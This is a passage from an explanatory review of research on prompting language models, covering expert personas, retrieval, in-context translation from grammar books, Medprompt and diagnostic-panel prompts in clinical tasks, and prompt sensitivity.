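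The Bayesian account of prompting could explain this asymmetry. A doctoral-level physics question is already strong evidence that a competent answer should follow, so calling the model a "world-class physics expert" adds little. The persona of a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese is evidence for a very different kind of answer. Every condition, including the one without a persona, also had a standing instruction that described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what a specific role adds to general praise.

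An average effect near zero can hide large effects on individual questions. Basil and colleagues found that a persona could change performance dramatically on one question and in the opposite direction on another. A user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether the persona will help or hurt. Personas can still change an answer's tone and presentation. But Lennart Meincke, a co-author, told the school's publication Knowledge at Wharton that they matter little for factual work, since the capital of the UK is the same whether one asks a lawyer or a doctor.

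The result was the same for medical questions. The ophthalmology comparison tested five models on 300 multiple-choice questions from StatPearls, a question bank for medical training. The plain prompt asked for the single best answer and the reasoning behind it. The other prompt also asked for reasoning, but first told the model that it was an ophthalmology expert with advanced knowledge and described the task.

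| Model | Plain prompt | Expert persona | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.9% | 68.9% | 0.382 |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 69.0% | 0.959 |
| o3 | 78.8% | 79.7% | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6% | 74.2% | 0.914 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.7% | 82.8% | 0.658 |

Each percentage is based on 900 answers, three per question, so the study could have missed a real difference of two or three points. The choice of model mattered much more, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring 14 points higher than GPT-5 across both prompts.

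### The endocarditis result

Patel and colleagues' review misreports a result mentioned earlier that seems to contradict these findings. They write that an expert persona raised accuracy on antibiotic use in dentistry from 83.6% to 90.0% across seven models. In their source, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025), those figures are the best scores without and with the persona, and they belong to different models. With the persona, DeepSeek Reasoner rose from 83.6% to only 85.0%, while Grok 3 beta rose from 74.3% to 90.0%.

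The study tested ten models on 28 true/false questions, with five runs each. Their average accuracy was 70.3% without the persona and 76.7% with it. Nine models improved, and o3-mini fell from 81.4% to 79.3%.

The researchers describe the gains as not statistically significant, but their test may have been unable to detect them. Their signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with only five pairs. If they paired the five runs of each model, as seems likely, no gain could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. If the models were independent, nine improvements in ten would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The persona may therefore have helped on these questions, but 28 questions are too few to generalize much from.

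The persona probably did not supply the missing knowledge. Retrieval software had already placed passages from the 2021 guideline in the context of all ten models. The models also identified the 2021 version as the current one with or without the persona, so the persona did not point them to the right guideline either.

Three of the models had also answered the same questions in the 2024 study, which used the same persona but no retrieval.

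| Model | No guideline, no persona | No guideline, persona | Guideline, no persona | Guideline and persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0% | 71.4% | 62.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.9% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 79.3% |

The persona added at most 1.4 points without the guideline and between 5.7 and 10.0 points with it. Perhaps the persona, "an experienced dentist", made the models apply the passages more carefully. For Claude and Gemini, though, most of the gain only made up for accuracy they had lost when the researchers added retrieval. The scoring may also have contributed. It counted uncertain answers as wrong, so a persona that made a model commit to an answer could raise its score without improving its knowledge. These comparisons are rough because the researchers ran the tests on different dates, and the companies may have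 updated the models in between.

A higher score does not necessarily mean safer advice. In a letter to the journal, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) point out that withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve is far more dangerous than giving them to someone at low risk, yet accuracy counts both errors equally. *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* (Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu, 2026), a study of guidelines for treating tooth pulp, found that professional personas changed the balance between false positives and false negatives. The direction of the change varied by model, and the change was sometimes harmful.

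### How retrieval works and where it fails

If the model never learned a fact, the context has to include it. A user can paste it in, or retrieval software can search for it.

1. Software converted the guideline from a PDF to text and cut it into 117 passages of about 1,000 characters, which overlapped so that a sentence at a boundary kept some of its surroundings.
2. A small embedding model turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
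3. The same embedding model turned each question into a vector, and the software picked the passages whose vectors were most similar.
4. The software placed these passages in the context with the question, and the language model wrote an answer.

The usual measure of similarity between a question vector q and a passage vector d is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

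The cosine similarity of two text vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Search software can use this measure to match "heart valve replacement" with "prosthetic valve", even though the phrases share only one word. But a passage can be similar to a question without answering it. A paragraph on why doctors once gave antibiotics to patients with pacemakers may closely resemble a question about pacemakers and still lack the current recommendation.

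Retrieval works best with a small, authoritative set of documents. In the studies that Patel and colleagues review, the cardiology guideline that helped ChatGPT-4o also raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy, from 78.9% to 94.7%. In trauma radiology, a curated reading list raised a chatbot's accuracy in grading injuries from 48% to 87%. A system for advising on prostate cancer tests agreed with the guidelines 95.5% of the time. Junior doctors scored 62.3% from memory and only 74.1% when they could consult reference material.

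Sometimes the software finds the wrong passage or damages the right one. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suspect this happened with the heart guideline, which gives its drug regimens and list of high-risk conditions mainly in tables. If the software separates a dose from the row that names the drug, the model may never receive the two together. Questions about particular patients are also harder to match than direct requests for facts, because a patient's story is rarely worded like a guideline.

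Preparing and searching the documents better can help. In a sleep medicine study that Patel and colleagues review, retrieval initially lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 7.1%. The researchers then split the text along its table of contents and added exact-keyword search to the search by meaning. These changes reversed the loss, and accuracy on clinical cases rose by 6.1% on average.

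Even when the software finds the right passage, the model may overlook it or be distracted by the surrounding text. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite an experiment by Vishwanath and colleagues in which adding passages from a leading medical textbook changed models' accuracy by between −10.3% and +1.9%. They also cite Ozaki and colleagues, who found that models generally did better when the documents came before or after the whole question than when they came between other pieces of text. The Mayo Clinic review includes an evaluation of 2,000 hospital cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate overall without retrieval than with it.

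Retrieval is most likely to do harm when the model already knows the answer, because the extra text distracts it and adds little new information. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues think this explains why the guideline did not raise the three models' scores. The guideline is well known and was probably in their training data. Reasoning models also gained little or nothing from retrieval in a radiation oncology study, perhaps because working through intermediate steps had already helped them recall the facts.

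The retrieved text may also contradict what the model learned. GPT-4o cited outdated advice from the 2007 heart guideline when it had no documents to consult. With the 2021 text in context, a model should follow that text, but the method does not guarantee that it will. All ten models recognised the 2021 version as current, yet they got between 10% and 58% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and prompt. The study did not report how many of these errors came from old knowledge overriding the new text, so it is unclear how large this problem is in medicine.

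A retrieval system also has to be more useful than the document it draws on. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues had ten dental students answer the 28 questions alone and then, at least a month later, with help from DeepSeek Reasoner. The five postgraduates' average score rose from 85.0% to 86.4%, and the five undergraduates' fell from 82.9% to 79.3%. Neither change was significant, but both groups took over 70% longer with the model. As Mourão and Juliasse note, no group answered using the guideline alone, so the experiment did not test whether the model was more useful than the document.

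### Learning a language from a grammar book

Most medical models already contain a good deal of knowledge about the subject of the documents they retrieve. A harder test is to teach a model something almost entirely new. *Machine Translation from One Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tests language models on translation between English and Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts. The models could not have learned Kalamang in training, so the prompt supplied a linguist's grammar book. The models could translate to some extent but did worse than a person who had learned from the same materials.

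A grammar book contains both rules and translated example sentences. In one example, "sor" means "fish" and the ending "-at" marks it as the thing the dog ate. The book can explain this ending in a paragraph or show it in a sentence with an English translation. Tanzer and colleagues did not separate the effects of the rules from those of the examples. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, therefore split the book and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a correct one.

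| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Grammatical explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five example sentences for each word | About 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples produced most of the improvement with less than a fifth of the text. Adding the explanations made no difference for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the additional Kalamang words in the explanations. Across all their prompts, the score closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the context. When they laid out the example sentences more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis, the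 gap shrank to 0.7 points.

The last row of the table is the most useful for prompt writers. About 800 tokens of sentences, chosen for their similarity to the one being translated, scored higher than the entire book for translation into Kalamang and came within a point of it for translation from Kalamang.

Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the model could use the book's grammatical explanations to translate. But the book was written to describe Kalamang to linguists, not to teach it. The model did make some use of grammar when it was given as a short list of the language's general features. Adding this list to the examples raised accuracy by up to 3% over the examples alone when the model had to choose which of two Kalamang sentences had the correct word order.

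A stronger test of learning from rules requires a language with no examples and no resemblance to anything in the training data. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, invented pairs of languages and gave models the complete rules for translating between them. Each rule has one half for each language. A rule might state that a verb phrase is

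⟨verb + object, object + verb⟩,

so "open the box" in the first language becomes "the box open" in the second. Other rules replace the words, such as ⟨open, akemasu⟩ in the researchers' illustration with English and Japanese. Because the rules determine the correct translation, the researchers could check for an exact match.

GPT-5 was almost always right with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Since it could not have seen these languages before, it must have learned to translate them from the prompt. This contradicts a broad reading of the Kalamang result, that models cannot learn from rules at all. However, accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules that a human language would need, and noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. Changing the word order between the two languages made almost no difference. The most common mistakes were choosing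 the wrong word, inventing one or leaving a word untranslated. GPT-5 could evidently apply the rules for word order but had trouble finding the right entry in a long list, which is the problem retrieval is meant to solve.

The arrangement of the rules matters too. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts for Xibe, a language of north-west China, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. One prompt gave the model a dictionary and a flat list of the grammar rules relevant to the sentence. The other set out the same rules as steps, starting with individual words and combining them into larger phrases, and left blanks for the model to fill in the meaning of each part. For Chintang, the steps raised one small model's score by 23.4 points on a 100-point scale, as graded by an AI judge. The gains for Xibe were smaller, and the smallest model had mixed results.

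These steps came from an existing grammatical analysis of each sentence, so they gave the model not only the rules but also information about which words belonged together. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write such analyses, the models learned the format but filled it with errors. The prompt therefore supplied an analysis that the models could use but not reliably produce.

Training can nevertheless improve a model's general ability to use reference material. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, rewarded a model with 4 billion parameters for good translations from prompts that contained dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages. On five languages not included in this training, one of which was Kalamang, the model's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.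 When they removed the reference material, the trained model's score for translation into Kalamang fell from 0.35 to 0.17. The model had become better at using the material and had not simply memorised Kalamang.

Here too, the grammar passages contributed least. The researchers trained and tested further versions of the model, each without one kind of material. The score for translation into Kalamang fell by 0.084 without the dictionary, by 0.073 without the example sentences, and by only 0.015 without the grammar passages. The search method may partly explain this. It chose two grammar passages for each sentence by matching strings of text, and a passage that explains the right rule need not contain any of the sentence's words.

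Although translation differs from medicine, a clinician who pastes in a long guideline gives the model a similar task. It has to find the relevant recommendation, recognise that it applies to this patient and follow it correctly. The language experiments suggest that a short extract with a closely matching worked case would often help more than the full document. Pei and colleagues' results suggest also stating how the recommendation applies to the patient, although a clinician who can do that has already done much of the reasoning.

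## How prompting performs across clinical tasks

Medprompt, a prompting method from 2023, also relies on worked examples that closely match the question. On medical exams, it helped GPT-4, a general-purpose model, outscore models trained specifically for medicine. Researchers have since tried it on diagnosis, test selection and treatment, where it improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others.

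### Medprompt and medical exams

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes Medprompt, a method developed at Microsoft that builds a new prompt for every question and leaves GPT-4's weights unchanged.

1. An embedding model turns each of a set of practice questions into a vector.
2. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each practice question. The software keeps the question only if the answer is right, since a wrong answer makes the reasoning suspect.
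3. When a new question arrives, the software finds the five stored questions with the most similar vectors. It puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning and answers.
4. GPT-4 reasons through the new question five times, and the software shuffles the answer options each time.
5. The software picks the answer that GPT-4 chose most often.

Shuffling the answer options corrects for position bias. If GPT-4 tends to pick option B when it is uncertain, a fixed order favors the same wrong answer in every run. Changing the order each time spreads the biased votes over several answers.

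The table compares Medprompt with a simpler prompt of five fixed examples and with Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned on medical questions.

| Question set | GPT-4, five fixed examples | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam style) | 81.4% | 86.5% | 90.2% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 75.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
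| Clinical knowledge | 86.4% | 88.7% | 95.8% |
| Medical genetics | 92.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Anatomy | 80.0% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| Professional medicine | 93.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| College biology | 95.1% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| College medicine | 76.9% | 83.2% | 89.0% |

Medprompt scored higher than Med-PaLM 2 in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the other. It needed five calls to the model per question, while Med-PaLM 2's prompting scheme used up to 44. But GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 started from different base models, so the table doesn't show whether prompting beats fine-tuning. A fair test would apply both to the same model. Comparing GPT-4 with and without Medprompt does keep the model the same, and there Medprompt added 8.8 percentage points on MedQA.

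Nori and colleagues added the components one at a time to measure each one's contribution on MedQA. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, and worked examples and voting added 2.2 each, though these figures depend on the order in which the team added the components. GPT-4 was more accurate when the examples used reasoning it had written itself than when they used reasoning by clinical experts (86.9% against 83.8%), perhaps because its own reasoning was longer and more detailed.

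Voting improved GPT-4's score only slightly because the model mostly made the same mistakes in every run. A single run was right about 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five runs was right 90.2% of the time. If mistakes had occurred at random in each run, the vote would have been right 98.6% of the time. More votes could not have corrected the repeated mistakes, and with 20 examples and 11 votes, the score rose only to 90.6%.

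To avoid tuning the method to the test questions, the team also set aside 20% of each question set until the method was final. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest.

Medprompt is good evidence that a strong general model doesn't need medical fine-tuning to answer exam questions, but weaker evidence that a prompt can supply missing medical knowledge. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning itself, and voting adds no facts. The matched examples could add some, because they come with correct answers. But Medprompt improved scores over a bare question by about as much on exams in nursing, law, accounting and other subjects (7.3 points) as on the medical sets (7.1 points). This suggests that the method mainly helps GPT-4 use knowledge it already has.

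### The same exams with a reasoning model

A year later, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, made much of Medprompt unnecessary. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) report that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt and no examples. It beat GPT-4 with Medprompt on eight of nine question sets, losing only on the clinical knowledge set, by 93.6% to 95.8%.

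One of the nine sets was new and contained 275 questions from Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after o1-preview's training data ended. o1-preview answered them in Japanese and scored 98.2%, so it had not simply memorised familiar exams. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 92.7%.

The researchers then tested each of Medprompt's components separately on o1-preview. Adding five worked examples lowered its MedQA score, and examples did slightly more harm than good across all the question sets. A more detailed task description helped a little, and voting helped on every set. A prompt that told the model to take its time and ended with "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong" made it reason for longer and answer more accurately.

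Prompting could still save money, and a hospital on a small budget might reasonably have chosen prompting GPT-4o over using the newer o1-preview. On MedQA's 1,273 questions, GPT-4o reached about 88% with worked examples for roughly $5 and 92% with Medprompt for about $50, while o1-preview with five votes reached 96% for about $500.

With scores at 96%, MedQA is now of little use for distinguishing between better models or prompts. Some of its questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key, so 96% may be close to the highest score a model can legitimately get. Exam questions also supply all the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, which patients do not.

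### Five clinical tasks

Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, took Medprompt out of the exam hall. They used 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Each case leads through up to five tasks:

- differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms;
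- choosing essential immediate steps;
- choosing diagnostic tests;
- making the final diagnosis;
- recommending treatment.

The model picked from a list of options at each stage, and most questions had several right answers. Before each new task, it received the correct answers to the earlier ones, so an early mistake did not carry over into later tasks.

With plain prompts, the three models scored 97–98% on the final diagnosis, 74–82% on treatment, 71–78% on immediate steps and 62–72% on differential diagnosis. They managed only 39–51% on choosing tests. (These are each model's better results from two settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is. The setting made no significant difference.)

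The final diagnosis task left almost no room for improvement, so the researchers tried Medprompt on the other four tasks, with three worked examples and three votes. In one version they chose the examples that best matched the case, as in standard Medprompt, and in the other they chose them at random.

| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Medprompt, random examples | Medprompt, matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
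| Differential diagnosis | GPT-4o | 68.6% | 56.9% | 59.2% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | Not given in the text | 47.6% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| Immediate steps | GPT-4o | 61.8% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.3% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 62.2% | 70.2% | 74.1% |
| Choosing tests | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.5% | 66.8% | 71.5% |
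| | Llama 3.3 70B | 39.1% | 62.7% | 41.8% |
| Treatment | GPT-4o | 71.0% | 66.1% | 50.2% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.6% | 68.4% | 67.6% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8% | 69.5% | 69.5% |

(The paper describes both of Llama's results on differential diagnosis as using matched examples. The table assumes that the higher one used random examples.)

All three models did worst at choosing tests, and Medprompt raised all their scores on this task. Gemini gained 25 points with matched examples. On treatment, the same method lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 21 points. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that prescribing a way of reasoning helps a model that has no good approach of its own but hinders one that does. The pattern fits this explanation fairly well, though they did not test it directly.

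The gains on choosing tests suggest that prompting can sometimes fix a weak baseline. Gemini went from 46.5% to 71.5% with no change to its weights, so a low score with a plain prompt may reflect a failure to elicit an ability the model already has. GPT-4o, however, still scored below 40% with either version.

### How far to trust the five-task results

The scoring makes the gains hard to interpret. A model's accuracy on a question was the share of the correct options it chose, and Chai and Zomorrodi describe no penalty for wrong choices. If four of ten tests were correct, a model that chose only those four would score 100%, but so would a model that chose all ten. A model that chose two correct tests and no wrong ones would score 50%.

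The published scores do not count wrong options, so a prompt could raise the score simply by making the model select more options. The worked examples might have this effect, because they show how many options the answer key tends to accept. GPT-4o's lower score on treatment might also mean that it became more selective. The published scores are not enough to test either explanation.

The samples are also small. Only 12 of the 36 cases included the immediate-steps task, and about 30% of the cases went into the pool of examples, which left roughly eight for testing. Each case was worth about 12 points, so Llama's gain of 11.9 points on that task is equivalent to one case going from completely wrong to completely right. About 15 cases were left for evaluating the choice of tests, and Gemini's gain on that task is equivalent to nearly four of them. The researchers ran every question three times,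 which reduces random variation in the answers but does not add cases. They report no significance tests for the differences between prompts.

The study's method of dividing the cases may have put Medprompt at a disadvantage. Each model first tried the cases using step-by-step reasoning. Cases it solved could become worked examples, and cases it failed went into the test set. Step-by-step reasoning is part of Medprompt, so Medprompt was tested on cases where that part had already failed. This could explain some of the losses, but it makes the gains on choosing medical tests more impressive. The method also gave each model its own test set, so the models can't be compared fairly.

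Random and matched examples each did better in five of the eleven comparisons that the paper's figures allow, and they tied in the other. Llama's score for choosing tests was almost 21 points higher with random examples than with matched ones. But the experiment was a poor test of matching. For immediate steps, the pool contained about four cases, so any two selections of three would share at least two. Even the best match in such a small pool may not resemble the patient much. Nori and colleagues recommend matching when the pool of practice questions is large.

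All three models were also old by the time the paper appeared in December 2025. Its figures show that one prompt can improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others in the same clinic, but they are a poor guide to which tasks prompting will help with current models.

### Choosing tests when tests cost money

Unnecessary tests are a problem with language models. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. A better experiment would charge the model for every test it orders.

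In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested step-by-step diagnosis on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model holds the case file and reveals only what the first one asks for, while software adds up the costs. Twenty-one generalist doctors from the US and UK, working without reference material, solved 19.9% of the cases they attempted.

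The researchers compared a minimal prompt with MAI-DxO, a system that leaves the weights unchanged and has one model play a panel of five doctors. The first doctor keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses. The second picks the tests that best distinguish among them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The table gives results for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

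| Setup | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a minimal prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | About $2,400 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels and a final decision | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, and weaker models gained the most. For o3, the 3.3-point gain from a single panel was not statistically significant, but the cost saving was, so the better prompt did not work by ordering every test.

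One patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With the minimal prompt, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

Unlike the "expert physician" personas, which made little difference on factual questions, each of these roles includes an instruction about what to do next, such as looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The panel adds a method of investigation that doctors helped to design, but relies on the model's existing medical knowledge. This is the best clinical evidence that a prompt can repair weak reasoning when the model has the necessary knowledge.

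The comparison is still somewhat biased towards the panel, because the minimal prompt explained little beyond how to order tests and ask questions. A single page of good advice might have achieved part of the gain. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so we can't tell from these cases how often the panel would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The gains did hold on 56 recent cases that the team held back until the method was final. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

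### Reading patient records

Written reasoning was the most useful part of Medprompt on exams, but it worsened performance in a large test on clinical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared asking for the answer alone with asking for step-by-step reasoning first, across 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks used health records, case reports and online consultations, and included finding drugs and diagnoses in a note, classifying patients and summarising.

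Asking for reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points. Rewording the prompts in four ways did not reverse the effect in the four models rechecked.

Weaker models lost the most, whereas they had gained the most with the diagnostic panel prompt. The panel prompt gives a model a method to follow, while "Solve it in a step by step fashion" only instructs it to reason, so a weak model has to find its own method.

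The loss probably also depends on the type of task. Finding a drug name in a note requires close reading and little deduction, and each extra sentence of reasoning can drift from what the note says. Wu and colleagues found that the loss grew with the length of the reasoning and was smaller when the reasoning kept to the medical concepts in the original text. Part of the loss may also come from the scoring, which for summaries and some questions measured how many words the answer shared with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words would have lost marks.

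Small models can fail on clinical questions because they cannot follow instructions, even if they have medical knowledge. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) covers five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. One of them, Meditron-7B, had extra training on medical text but none in following instructions, and it failed almost completely on questions that required a structured answer. Role-play prompts lowered accuracy for all five models on all three sets of clinical questions.

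Strong models are less sensitive to wording, so better phrasing helps them less. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests with medical images and patient histories, Gemini 3 Pro's answers agreed almost perfectly across differently worded prompts (0.964, where 1 is perfect). GPT-5 scored 0.947, while weaker open models often changed their answers.

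### Diagnosis from incomplete information

A widely reported study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 models on 29 MSD Manual cases. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The results seem to show that current models are very poor at differential diagnosis. The hospital group's announcement, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, says that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper makes the slightly weaker claim that the failure rate often exceeded 80%.

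That failure rate comes from a strict rule, under which an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists ten conditions as options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10), so it would fail about 80% of the questions despite judging most conditions correctly. The rule hardly affects final diagnosis, which usually has a single right answer.

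A gap remains after allowing for this. Rao and colleagues statistically modeled accuracy on individual questions and estimated that it was about 21 points higher for final diagnosis than for differential diagnosis. Chai and Zomorrodi also found a large gap on cases from the same manual, even though they gave partial credit.

The study's headline score, called PrIME-LLM, needs similar care. The researchers plot a model's accuracy on five types of question as a five-sided shape and divide its area by the area for a perfect model. If r₁ to r₅ are the five accuracies in order around the chart, this works out as

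(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5.

Multiplying two accuracies lowers all the scores and spreads them further apart. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on everything scores 0.81, and one with 80% scores 0.64. The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78 on this measure, while their overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. They ranked in almost the same order on both measures.

Rao and colleagues used the manual's questions unchanged. They turned off web search, left optional reasoning settings disabled wherever they could, and gave the models no guidelines, calculators or other tools. They describe the results as a baseline, not the best the models can do. The settings may matter a good deal, since models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 on the study's measure and the others averaged 0.67. The study therefore shows that a plain prompt is not enough for a reliable differential diagnosis,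 but it doesn't rule out that a better prompt would be enough.

Later tests in 2026 also found models weaker at clinical decisions than at medical knowledge. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) covers ten systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians. All ten scored close to full marks on guideline knowledge. On realistic cases, scored from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.770 for picking out the relevant clinical information, 0.392 for calculations and 0.366 for applying evidence. They averaged only 0.160 for the final recommendation, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 0.246.

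*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a test with 2,005 decisions, most from American cancer guidelines. The errors were concentrated where a model first had to choose which branch of a guideline applied to the patient. Pasting in the whole guideline would not necessarily help, because the model would still have to choose the branch. In 3–9% of the questions, models stated the correct next step in their reasoning and then gave a different answer, so these errors, at least, were not due to missing knowledge.

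A model may also fail to request the facts it needs. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases. Each model had to request test results one at a time, over three rounds that ran from the first appointment to long-term treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. All 32 models did worst on differential diagnosis.

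Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), though this may be because stronger models are better at both. The models obtained about 57% of the information in the first two rounds but 26% in the third, where several made only one or two requests before recommending treatment. They often did not read genetic results that would have determined the right drug. About a third of all requests were invalid or came too early to return a result, which may have made further requests less likely.

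Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in seeking information, not in medical knowledge. They compared models, not prompts, so their results don't show how much a better prompt would help. An obvious prompt to try would tell the model to check the genetic results before it recommends a drug. The diagnostic panel's success suggests that such instructions can work, but someone who understands blood cancer would have to decide which results the prompt should name.

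## The cost of finding a good prompt

The fourth premise of the argument against prompting is that good prompts come from trial and error, and that the gains do not carry over to other tasks. For example, a hospital might tell a model to check the genetic results before it recommends a drug. Although this prompt sounds sensible, the hospital would have to test it on cases with known answers to find out whether it works.

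### Why prompt design is trial and error

No existing theory predicts how a particular wording will affect a particular model. The Bayesian account could do so only for someone who knew the training data in detail. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) instead treats the model as a mathematical function and applies a Taylor expansion, which in its simplest form is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ.

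In this formula, x stands for the vectors of the original prompt, δ for a small change to them, and ∇f for how strongly the output responds to each number in x. The formula helps explain prompt sensitivity, because two prompts with the same meaning still have different vectors. It is less useful for choosing a wording, because computing ∇f requires access to the model's weights and a paraphrase probably changes too much of the prompt for the approximation to hold.

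Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard in the worst case, so people try several wordings and keep the one that works. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of the field, describes language models as "being cajoled, not programmed" and notes that details of a prompt can matter for no obvious reason. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) describes prompt engineering as often being a brute-force search or a set of tricks that the engineer does not try to understand.

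People without training in AI tend to search badly for prompts. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave such people a prototype chatbot design tool that let them evaluate their prompts systematically. The researchers found that participants still explored prompts "opportunistically, not systematically", and generalised too readily from what they saw.

### Whether newer models are steadier

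The best-known evidence of prompt sensitivity comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which kept the words of each prompt and changed only its format, such as capital letters, line breaks and the punctuation between "Passage" and the text that followed. Across 53 tasks with ten random formats each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between formats. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another.

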